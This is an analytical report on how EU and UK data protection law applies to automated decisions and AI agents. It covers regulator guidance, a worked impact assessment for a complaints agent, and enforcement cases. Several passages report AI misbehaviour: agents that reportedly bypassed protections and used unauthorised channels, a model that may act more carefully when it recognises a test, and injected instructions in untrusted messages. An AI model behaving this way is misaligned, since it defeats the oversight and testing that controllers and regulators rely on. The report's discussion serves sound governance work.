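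Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the software affected.

Earlier, in 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million over its algorithmic management of riders. Foodinho scored its riders, partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and let those with the best scores book shifts first. A rider with a low score could lose much of his work without being dismissed. The authority found that riders had no proper procedure for reaching a human or contesting the results.

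In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million, in a case that concerned more than 35,000 riders. It had opened the investigation after a young rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in 2022. After his death, the company's system sent him an automatic message closing his account for breaking its terms. Even a minimally attentive reviewer would have stopped that message, and much of the case for Article 22 rests on such obvious errors.

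### Do reviewers correct the system?

Most errors are harder to see, and several experiments suggest that people often miss them. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override the system.

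In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

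Expertise helps people resist bad advice from a machine, but less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so even they followed the wrong suggestion, or made some other error, more than half the time.

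These studies used artificial cases, and participants may be more careful when the consequences are real. In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge did not simply approve an algorithm's recommendations on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1,900 criminal cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

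One plausible reason is that a judge has other information, including the case file and what the defence says in court, and expects to disagree with people. As far as the Court of Appeal could tell, the Kraków team looked at a signal from the software and did not speak to the driver. A reviewer who has only the information the system used has little basis for disagreeing with its output.

There is also evidence that a human can make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. If a bank's model is more accurate than its loan officers, compulsory human review may therefore increase mistakes. A supporter of Article 22 can reply that accuracy is not its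 only purpose. An applicant may have something to say that is not in her data, and a human reviewer, unlike a statistical model, can ask her about it.

### More than a signature?

Article 22 constrains automated systems more through its prohibition and the right to an explanation than through human review. SCHUFA can no longer rely on somebody else signing the refusal. Uber has stopped the practices the Dutch authority fined it for. A lender that wants to automate its decisions needs an exception and a model simple enough to explain. The legal test for human involvement is a weaker constraint because it concerns the reviewer's authority, competence and conduct. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment might well have passed it while approving discriminatory decisions.

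Even weak review can be useful if it happens before a decision is issued. If a bank wrongly refuses 200 people a month and reviews only the one in ten who ask, it corrects at most 20 of these errors. If its staff instead checked every refusal before it was issued and caught 30% of the errors, they would correct 60. Review in advance corrects more errors as long as staff catch more than one in ten, but they have to read far more files and will sometimes overturn a correct refusal.

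A court will have difficulty telling a poor reviewer from a good one. Suppose a bank's system refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A perfect reviewer upholds 950 of them, one who catches half the errors upholds 975, and one who signs everything upholds 1,000. All three agree with the system in at least 95% of cases, so the agreement rate alone proves little. The bank could learn much more by adding 40 invented files with known errors. A reviewer who catches 36 of those errors is plainly reading the files, unlike one who catches four. Neither the CJEU nor the Amsterdam court has required such a test, but a bank that ran one would have the evidence of human review that Uber lacked.

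## Whether an AI agent can be kept within limits set in advance

Most of what an AI agent does with personal data consists of steps such as opening a file, running a search or sending a message. It may take thousands of these steps a day, and they are not decisions that anyone could send to a human reviewer. For such steps, the GDPR relies largely on planning. Under Article 35(7), an impact assessment must describe the planned operations and their purposes, explain why they are necessary, assess the risks to people and set out measures against those risks. But an agent determines much of this while it runs, so lawyers disagree about whether a controller can honestly complete an impact assessment for one.

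In its February 2026 guidance on agents, the AEPD says it thinks that talk of agents creates a good deal of confusion. One of its examples is an agent that finds a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates and the weather, and buys the tickets. An office assistant or a travel agency would use the same data and services, and their work can be assessed. The AEPD advises controllers to work out first what the law would require if people did the job, and then to consider what the agent changes.

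### What an agent changes, according to the Spanish authority

An AI agent that has booked fifty trips may book the next one differently, whereas a human assistant would probably book it in much the same way. The AEPD explains that one different word fragment, or a short delay in another service's reply, can change the agent's whole plan. Checks before deployment are therefore "fragile", because the same input can later lead to a very different sequence of actions. Errors are also hard to investigate if nobody can reproduce them.

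The AEPD proposes recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, and then replaying the case. That should work fairly well for a model on the controller's own servers. But a customer of a hosted model may not have access to all the settings, and a log cannot restore an outside website to the state it was in when the agent used it.

Longer tasks increase the risk of error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The AEPD describes an agent that words a database query badly, receives incomplete data about someone, treats the data as complete and acts on false conclusions.

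An agent's memory can also lead it to use personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations, so developers add a store that the agent can search later. The store may hold facts about users, records of earlier tasks and working rules that the agent has refined itself. Suppose a company uses one agent for both complaints and recruitment and keeps everything in a single store. If a woman mentions her illness in a complaint, the agent could retrieve that information when she applies for a job. The company would then have breached purpose limitation, although nobody had decided to reuse her message.

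The AEPD instead suggests dividing the memory by purpose, and if necessary by case and user. It also recommends expiry dates and, in some cases, switching off long-term memory. It notes that this differs from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

Logs are also a kind of memory, and they can become a detailed record of what a controller's employees do all day. If several tasks share one language model, that model's log will collect personal data from every task. The AEPD suggests that the shared model should log only the source and type of each request, while the controller keeps a fuller log for each task.

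### The limits it recommends

The AEPD lists dozens of measures and warns that adding them without evidence that they work is "security theatre". Several of the measures restrict what an agent can access. For each task, the controller can list the approved tools and data sources. Ordinary software can check the agent's requests to a tool and the tool's responses. It can also stop the agent after a fixed number of steps, or when the agent starts to open records in bulk.

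Other measures restrict what the agent can do on its own. The AEPD wants human approval before sensitive actions, especially irreversible ones such as permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. It suggests the same for unusual behaviour, such as an attempt to open a database unrelated to the agent's job. Where an agent can alter personal data, the controller should consider a way to reverse the change. The controller can also set the main stages of a task itself, as a law firm might for a lawsuit, and let the agent work out the details of each.

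The controller therefore chooses how much freedom an agent has, and the AEPD expects it to justify that choice with evidence and document it. The options range from an agent that proposes actions for a person to carry out to one that acts while a person watches. The AEPD warns controllers not to use the person watching as a scapegoat for a badly designed system. It also tells them to assume that failures will happen and to design the processing so that those failures do little harm.

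### The British regulator's position

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* covers many of the same issues in less technical detail. It is part of a January 2026 report that, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out, is explicitly not guidance. The ICO concedes that developers and deployers do not fully control how agents behave, but adds that "they retain control over whether to deploy those systems or not", and over how much risk they tolerate. The point about deployment reflects the strict view, while the one about risk fits the proportionate view better, since an organisation that may accept some risk has not guaranteed a result.

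The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* states more bluntly that "agentic systems must never take actions that break the law." This is hard to reconcile with the AEPD's advice to treat failures as certain, unless the ICO means it as an aim rather than a condition for using an agent.

The two authorities largely agree on access. The ICO says organisations should not let an agent see information just because it might be useful one day, and it compares this to the principle of least privilege, under which each user of a computer system gets only the permissions the job requires. Some of the people it consulted favoured opening up access gradually as an agent proved reliable. Others wanted agents to have more information from the start, because context helps them perform better, and some warned that an agent without enough data and tools could do little. The ICO does not deny that limiting access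 has this drawback.

The ICO also asks organisations to assess whether an agent could infer sensitive data while pursuing a purpose that does not involve any. If it could, they need a condition under Article 9 or a technical way to prevent the inference. This is demanding because here the organisation must forecast what the model might do.

The ICO's call for evidence on agents shows how unsettled the details are. Rijo counts 30 requests in it, eight about transparency and only three about fairness and purpose limitation. The ICO asks how organisations keep users' sessions separate, and how they keep logs that record which agent took each action and make tampering detectable. It also asks for real examples of how organisations decided that a new purpose was compatible with the original one, which suggests that it has not seen many. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described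 its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### An impact assessment for a complaints agent

An energy supplier might receive 5,000 complaints a month in a shared mailbox and want an agent to read each message, look up the customer's account, write an answer and refund small overcharges.

According to the AEPD, whether using an agent requires an impact assessment depends on the processing. This supplier would be unwise to skip one, because people who complain about a heating bill often mention illness, debt or a family crisis. The agent will therefore read sensitive data about customers and their relatives, even if the supplier doesn't want it to.

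The assessment must begin by describing the processing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Its entry for a customer-service agent includes searching a knowledge base, retrieving order histories, sending replies, issuing refunds, changing orders, opening tickets and scheduling callbacks. The supplier can write this list without knowing which steps the agent will take for a particular complaint, because it covers everything the agent could do. The people affected include customers, anyone they mention and the employees whose names appear in the account notes.

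The supplier must also state a purpose. "Answering complaints about bills and correcting errors in them" is specific enough to exclude other uses, such as identifying customers who may be about to leave. "Customer relations" would allow nearly any use, and the ICO warns that organisations may choose such broad purposes to cover whatever an agent might do.

Necessity also limits which data the agent may use. To answer a complaint about a bill, the agent needs the invoices and meter readings for the disputed period, but not the customer's bank details or recordings of her calls. The AEPD would also apply minimisation to individual steps. The software that sends a reply needs the recipient's name, but the software that checks its grammar does not. The sending software has no reason to analyse the text.

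The supplier then has to match risks with measures. Its table might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Limit that ordinary software enforces | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads another customer's account | The lookup tool opens only the account linked to the complaint | Nothing |
| It sends a reply to a stranger | The reply tool writes only to the address on file | Nothing |
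| It carries details from one complaint into another | Each case starts with an empty memory | Nothing |
| It deletes records | It has no permission to delete | Whether the notes it adds are accurate |
| It refunds too much | €50 per refund and €1,000 a day | Wrong refunds below those limits |
| It tells a customer she owes money when she does not | A separate program calculates the balance | Whether the agent explains the balance correctly |
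| It mentions her illness in a letter that her family may open | None, if she wrote about it in her complaint | Nearly all of the risk |
| It guesses that she is ill or poor and treats her differently | It sees fewer fields, which helps a little | Most of the risk |

The limits in the middle column work only if they are enforced outside the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies this as one of the main security problems specific to agents. An instruction to the agent to open only the relevant account would not meet this condition. In the airport-ride tests by Biéchy and colleagues, an instruction to protect privacy reduced the use of confidential sources by about one percentage point.

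If a clerk has linked a complaint to the wrong account, or the customer has moved house, the agent will still write to the wrong person even if it behaves correctly. But such errors are familiar, and the lookup tool makes them the same way every time, so ordinary software tests can find them.

The last two rows differ because the agent needs the information it might misuse. It has to read the message about the illness to answer it. An access limit controls what an agent can reach, but has little effect on what it then infers or writes.

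### When an agent has too much freedom

The AEPD offers a quick check for designs like this, the "Rule of 2", which began in browser security. An agent without human supervision should never combine all three of these: processing messages or other material that nobody has vetted, having access to sensitive information, and acting automatically. Otherwise, a stranger's message could contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The AEPD says nobody should allow, for example, an agent that answers email automatically and has unrestricted access to sensitive information.

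The supplier's agent comes close to that example. The supplier could have an employee approve every reply. At two minutes each, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. It could remove the agent's access to accounts, so that the agent answered only general questions and passed the rest to staff. Or it could replace the mailbox with a form that offers fixed choices, though customers with unusual complaints would find it frustrating.

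It might also argue that it has already removed most of the danger. With the limits in the table, the worst a malicious message could do is make the agent send a strange letter to the customer herself or refund €50 that is not owed. This argument is reasonable for ordinary billing data, and the AEPD itself presents the rule as a simplified minimum to start from. The argument would be much weaker if the accounts contained medical notes, as they may for customers who depend on electrical equipment at home.

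Some complaints should go to a person in any case. If rejecting a complaint could lead to a family losing its electricity, the rejection probably has a significant effect under Article 22, so the supplier could automate it only under one of that article's exceptions.

### What a clean test proves

For the risks that depend on the model, the assessment needs an estimate of how often they occur. For example, the supplier might want to show that its agent needlessly mentions a customer's illness in fewer than one in 5,000 replies, or less than once a month on average.

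If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A test with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the highest rate not ruled out is roughly 3/n. To get this below 1 in 5,000, the supplier needs about 15,000 trials without a failure. A hundred trials without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 3%, which at this volume could still mean 150 such letters a month.

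If the agent fails once during the test, the number of trials required rises from 15,000 to about 23,700. Even an agent that errs on average once in 50,000 replies, a tenth of the target error rate, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 15,000 trials.

Even if the trials cost little to run, somebody has to judge the replies. At two minutes each, 15,000 replies take 500 hours. A program can easily check whether a reply contains another customer's account number, but deciding whether a sentence hints at an illness takes judgement. If the person or program judging the replies misses three failures in ten, finding no failures in 15,000 replies supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,500.

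Tests are much better at showing that an agent exceeds its limits than at showing that it stays within them. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents took data they did not need in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Even at 7%, a supplier running fifty trials would have about a 97% chance of detecting the problem. But a perfect score on all 1,182 of their test cases would establish only that the rate was below about 1 in 394.

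### Why the result may not last

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A supplier that writes 150 complaints and runs each one a hundred times has 15,000 trials but has learned how the agent handles only 150 complaints. The agent might handle complaints from bereaved relatives badly. If these make up 1% of real complaints, there is about a 22% chance that a random selection of 150 includes none of them.

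It also assumes that the system and the complaints stay the same. An update to the model can make the result out of date, as it could for the hospital that tested its letter-writing agent. If prices rise sharply in January, the complaints will change even if the model does not. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier cases also changes slightly during the test itself.

Even a long run of good results in one setting may not show how an AI agent will behave in another. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second agent as its manager, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But in the newsroom at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system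 lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

The supplier would learn no more about the agent's ordinary behaviour from 150,000 trials than from 15,000 if the model can distinguish tests from real use. The model may handle a complaint it recognises as invented more carefully than a real one, in which case the trials would measure only how the agent behaves when tested.

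Testing on real work is probably the best answer. The AEPD suggests introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, and letting them observe before they act. The supplier could have its agent draft replies for three months while employees continued to write the real ones. That would produce 15,000 drafts, all based on genuine complaints, so the model would have no invented messages to recognise. The supplier would save no labour during those months. An update in the second month would also invalidate the count, which is why the AEPD wants controllers to decide when updates take effect and to be able to reverse them.

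The AEPD also recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases with known correct results and rerunning them after every change. With 300 cases, the supplier would have about a 95% chance of noticing that an update had raised the failure rate to 1%. It would probably not notice a rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000.

### Does an assessment need a forecast?

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that rules written for conventional AI assume that people can set meaningful limits on a system when it is deployed, that its risks are fairly stable, and that everyone involved has a clear role. Agents strain all three assumptions. The paper is about the EU's AI Act, but its objection also applies to the GDPR's impact assessment. The supplier has to finish that assessment before the agent reads its first complaint, so on this argument the supplier is assessing behaviour that does not exist yet.

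One possible reply is that the first three rows of the supplier's table contain no prediction about the agent's behaviour. The agent cannot open a stranger's account, however it behaves and whichever model it runs on. The GDPR also allows for changes in processing. Article 35(11) requires the controller to review the assessment at least when the risk changes, and a new model or tool would be an obvious reason for a review.

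The critics can answer that the reply works because a complaints agent has a narrow job. A general assistant might have access to an employee's mailbox, calendar, files and web browser, and permission to use any online service it finds helpful. An inventory of what it could do would include almost everything, and the middle column of its table would be nearly empty. A job that vague hardly amounts to a specified purpose, so the assistant's owner could not show that such access was necessary.

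The GDPR therefore leaves room for agents with defined tasks, but very little for agents with open-ended ones. Supporters of the strict view would say the law is working properly, while supporters of relaxation would point out that many people want to buy open-ended agents. The critics' objection is strongest for these agents, and it does not show that controllers cannot assess agents with defined tasks.

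Limits on individual agents can still fail when several agents work together. Suppose the complaints agent adds a note to a ticket saying that a customer is on dialysis. A second agent, which chases unpaid bills, is allowed to read tickets and uses the note to predict that she will soon be unable to pay. Both agents have stayed within their permissions, and a separate assessment of each might find nothing wrong. The ICO notes that splitting work among specialised agents may improve accuracy but makes it harder to see what data the system is using and where. The supplier would have to treat the ticket system as a channel between the two agents, and perhaps let the complaints agent write only a category and an amount there.

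## What enforcement has changed in practice

An energy supplier that limits its complaints agent does so partly because a data protection authority could punish it otherwise. How seriously companies take that threat depends on what authorities have done so far. To judge that record, it is more useful to look at what the authority demanded, what the company changed and whether the model itself changed than at the size of the fine. A company can pay a large fine and leave its system unchanged, while a few meetings with a regulator may stop it from training on millions of people's messages.

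| Case | What the authority ordered or obtained | What the company changed | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023–2026 | A halt to processing, then a €15 million fine and an information campaign, which a court annulled | Took ChatGPT offline for four weeks; added notices, an objection form and an age check | None required |
| Replika, Italy, 2023–2025 | A halt to processing, then a €5 million fine | Age checks and a new privacy notice | None required |
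| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | A halt to processing | The app left Italian app stores | None |
| Clearview AI, several countries, since 2021 | Fines of about €96 million in the EU; deletion of residents' faces | Very little in Europe | None known |
| Snap, UK, 2023–2024 | A preliminary notice, never a final one | A more thorough risk assessment and added safeguards | None required |
| X (Grok), Ireland, 2024 | A promise in court | Stopped training on about twelve weeks of posts | No retraining required |
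| Meta, Ireland, 2024–2025 | A pause and recommendations | Delayed training by about eleven months; better notices and objection forms | Trained without objectors' own posts |
| Ten AI developers, UK, 2025–2026 | Commitments | Clearer information, easier use of rights, tougher checks on safeguards | Not publicly known |
| Companies offering agents, Ireland, 2026 | Commitments | Dropped plans to train on private messages | Future models should not learn from those messages |

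### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training on that data, produced false statements about people and did not check users' ages. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations ten days before the order. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

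The Garante then set conditions for the service's return, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April. OpenAI had published an explanation of its training, given Europeans a form for objecting to it, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It had also told the Garante that it could not, for technical reasons, correct the model's false statements about people, and offered erasure instead. A year later the EDPB's taskforce said that technical impossibility was no excuse. But the Garante, the only authority that had got ChatGPT taken offline, had let it return with that problem unsolved, and as far as outsiders could tell the model had not changed.

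The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, it had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) explains that OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. Neither penalty would have changed the model, despite the Garante's finding about its training.

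The Court of Rome suspended the decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). WSGR, a law firm that counts OpenAI as a client, reports in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) that the annulment removed both the fine and the campaign.

The ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The court held that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was not entitled to judge OpenAI. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, but it set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its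 decision. The judge did not clear the company, and three years after the first order, no court had decided whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. This is unhelpful to the people whose data it used and to any developer that wants to know the rules.

The four weeks offline led to more change than the twenty months of investigation that followed. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back quickly, so in April 2023 it made changes that the annulment three years later did not undo.

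### Replika and DeepSeek

In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the American maker of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because the app did nothing to keep children out. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis and informing users poorly. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. The subtitle of a Cross-Border Data Forum piece, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", overlooks this case in describing European enforcement against generative AI.

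Replika's behaviour did change in February 2023, when Luka stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic role play, to the distress of many users. The Garante's order may have contributed, but the timing alone can't establish that. The order was about children and legal bases and applied only to Italy, whereas Luka changed the product for everyone, then restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before February.

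An order can do little once a model is public, as the case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, and the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Within days the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. However, DeepSeek had published its model for download, so anyone in Italy could still run a copy that the company did not control.

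DeepSeek's attitude seems to have softened since. The Irish authority has supervised it, and it is one of the ten companies that made commitments to the British authority.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. The difficulty in enforcement has been making an American company pay fines. Foreseeability has never been an issue, because the system does what the company built it to do.

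Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The EU fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of it. The company has no office in the EU and says the GDPR does not apply to it. Several authorities also ordered it to delete their residents' data, with no visible result.

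The UK's ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because it thought UK data protection law did not apply to a company whose customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back, so the fine was still in dispute more than three years after the ICO imposed it.

Authorities and campaigners have therefore started to look at the people who run Clearview. The Dutch data protection authority said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria in October 2025. The risk of personal liability or prosecution may deter directors who want to travel to Europe more than another €20 million fine would.

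Clearview is an extreme case because it has almost nothing to lose from a fine or a ban. The GDPR has more power over American companies such as OpenAI, Meta and X, which have offices, customers and revenue in Europe. They have more to lose from a ban than from a fine.

### Snap's risk assessment

In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat, an app with many teenage users. That October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice setting out its provisional view that Snap had not properly assessed the risks before launch. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in the UK until it had done so.

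Snap did the assessment again, more thoroughly, and showed the ICO the safeguards it had put in place. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final notice.

Snap did eventually assess the risks, as the duty required, and some of the safeguards may have changed what My AI told teenagers. But the ICO was judging whether Snap had assessed and reduced the risks, and a company can meet that test without anyone having measured how often its chatbot gives a child bad advice. Snap also launched My AI before assessing it properly, although Article 35 requires the assessment to come first, and it was not fined for this.

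### Grok, Meta and LinkedIn

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It has mostly dealt with AI training by intervening before the training starts or soon after.

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that X agreed to suspend its use, for training, of EU users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The following month X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). It took four weeks, which is fast for a data protection case.

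X promised to stop using the posts for training, but this did not commit it to removing whatever Grok had already learned from them. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not make X retrain or withdraw a model. The *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a formal inquiry that the DPC opened in 2025 into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative models.

Grok's most serious trouble came from its outputs. Around the start of 2026, users had it produce sexualised images of real people, and X restricted the feature within weeks. That was a real change in behaviour, but data protection law was only part of the reason, since X faced online-safety regulators and angry governments as well as privacy authorities. The ICO's formal investigation into xAI, Grok's maker, was still under way in October 2026, according to Stan.

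Meta planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the summer of 2024 but suspended the plan at the request of the Data Protection Commission (DPC). After making improvements that the DPC considered in line with its recommendations, Meta began training on 27 May 2025 and had to report back by October 2025 (dates from Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025)). According to the DPC's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, users received notifications explaining how to object, and private posts were excluded.

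These measures did affect the model, because it was not trained on posts by people who had objected. The protection is incomplete, though, because a woman who objects can keep her own posts out of the training data but not her brother's public post about her divorce.

LinkedIn avoided a public confrontation by approaching the Data Protection Commission (DPC) first. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it intended to train generative models on members' data from early November. The DPC found several risks and made recommendations (*DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, 2025). LinkedIn had about eight months to address them before its planned launch, whereas Meta had to deal with similar objections after announcing its plans.

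### Five years of Irish supervision

Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI looks more like the LinkedIn case than the one against X. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss a product with the DPC before they start processing data. Between 2021 and 2025 this process covered about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. A DPC official said at a conference in May that AI accounted for 25% of the authority's engagement with controllers, and that 79% of that engagement concerned generative AI (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

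Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations. The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) says that it secured significant improvements in legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some controllers had reasons for saying little. For example, a company that explains how it detects fraud may help fraudsters avoid detection. The DPC told controllers that explanations given afterwards cannot replace the information they owe people before processing starts.

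It is hard to know how much all this changed the products. Better data minimisation could mean removing one field from a form or cutting off an agent's access to a mailbox. Companies can also ignore a recommendation more easily than an order, although they know that the DPC can respond by opening an inquiry or, as it did with X, going to court.

### Private messages and AI agents

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had promised not to train their models on private emails and direct messages read by agents or similar tools (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). The companies had planned to do so, but the DPC told them that such training seriously intruded on the private lives of users and non-users and did not comply with the GDPR. The DPC did not name the companies.

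The DPC also obtained commitments from several companies not to use sensitive data, such as health data, for training. Discussions on this were continuing.

These commitments all concern training data, not an agent's behaviour. The companies did not promise to limit which messages an agent opens, what it stores in its memory, what it infers or whom it writes to. The DPC confined the statement to training and said it would keep assessing other problems with agents.

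Suppose a woman emails a friend about her miscarriage, and the friend has connected an agent to her inbox. The company behind the agent has promised not to train its next model on the email. This protection is valuable because a memorised email is hard to remove from a model. But the agent can still read the email, make a note of it and mention it in a draft invitation to a baby shower. The promise does not cover the note, because keeping it for later use in the friend's account is not model training.

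Breaking one of the commitments would be risky, even though they are not formal orders. A company that had received this warning from the DPC could hardly claim ignorance to avoid a fine.

### Commitments to the British regulator

The ICO has also relied on negotiation. In 2025 it began to supervise eleven developers of large general-purpose models. It chose them based on the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of riskier training data. By October 2026 ten of them had changed their practices or promised to. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened the formal investigation.

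The ten developers agreed to give people clearer information and better ways to exercise their rights, and to check their safeguards more rigorously. The checks come closest to regulating behaviour, because they can reveal what a model does with personal data after training. The ICO says it will monitor whether the companies keep these commitments, but accepts that some problems remain unsolved, including how to remove someone's details from a trained model (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). At the same time, it published its expectations of developers, which broadly agree with the EDPB's but differ in practical detail on documentation and sensitive data, according to Jameson in *Mind the gap*.

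The ICO has gone further than the DPC in asking how agents behave. As Stan reports, it contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, because some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. So far the ICO has made enquiries and asked for evidence, but it has not announced an order requiring any developer to restrict what its agent does.

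### Orders to delete a model

An authority could act on the model itself by ordering the developer to delete it, and the EDPB accepts that this can be a proportionate response to unlawful training. The United States has the most experience with such orders, although it has no general federal privacy law. Its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained them by enforcing rules against unfair and deceptive business practices and rules on children's data.

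In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. The company had already collapsed. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had led users to believe it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on, but it was on by default for most users. It had also used some of their photographs to develop its own facial-recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement it had to delete the models as well as the photographs. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

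The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a judgment on the system's behaviour. Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed them around shops or accused them in front of others. The FTC required the company to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and barred it for five years from using such technology for surveillance.

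Other countries have used the remedy too. In 2025 South Korea's data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers, because the company had used Kakao Pay users' data without a proper legal basis.

No authority is publicly known to have ordered the deletion of a leading general-purpose model. The models that authorities have ordered companies to delete did one job, and the company had often built them from a single collection of data that it should not have used. Deleting such a model takes away what the company gained by breaking the law and little else. If a developer unlawfully used posts from one website, and these made up 0.5% of a general model's training text, deleting the model would also destroy what it had learned from the other 99.5%. An authority would have to explain why retraining, filtering or a fine was not enough.

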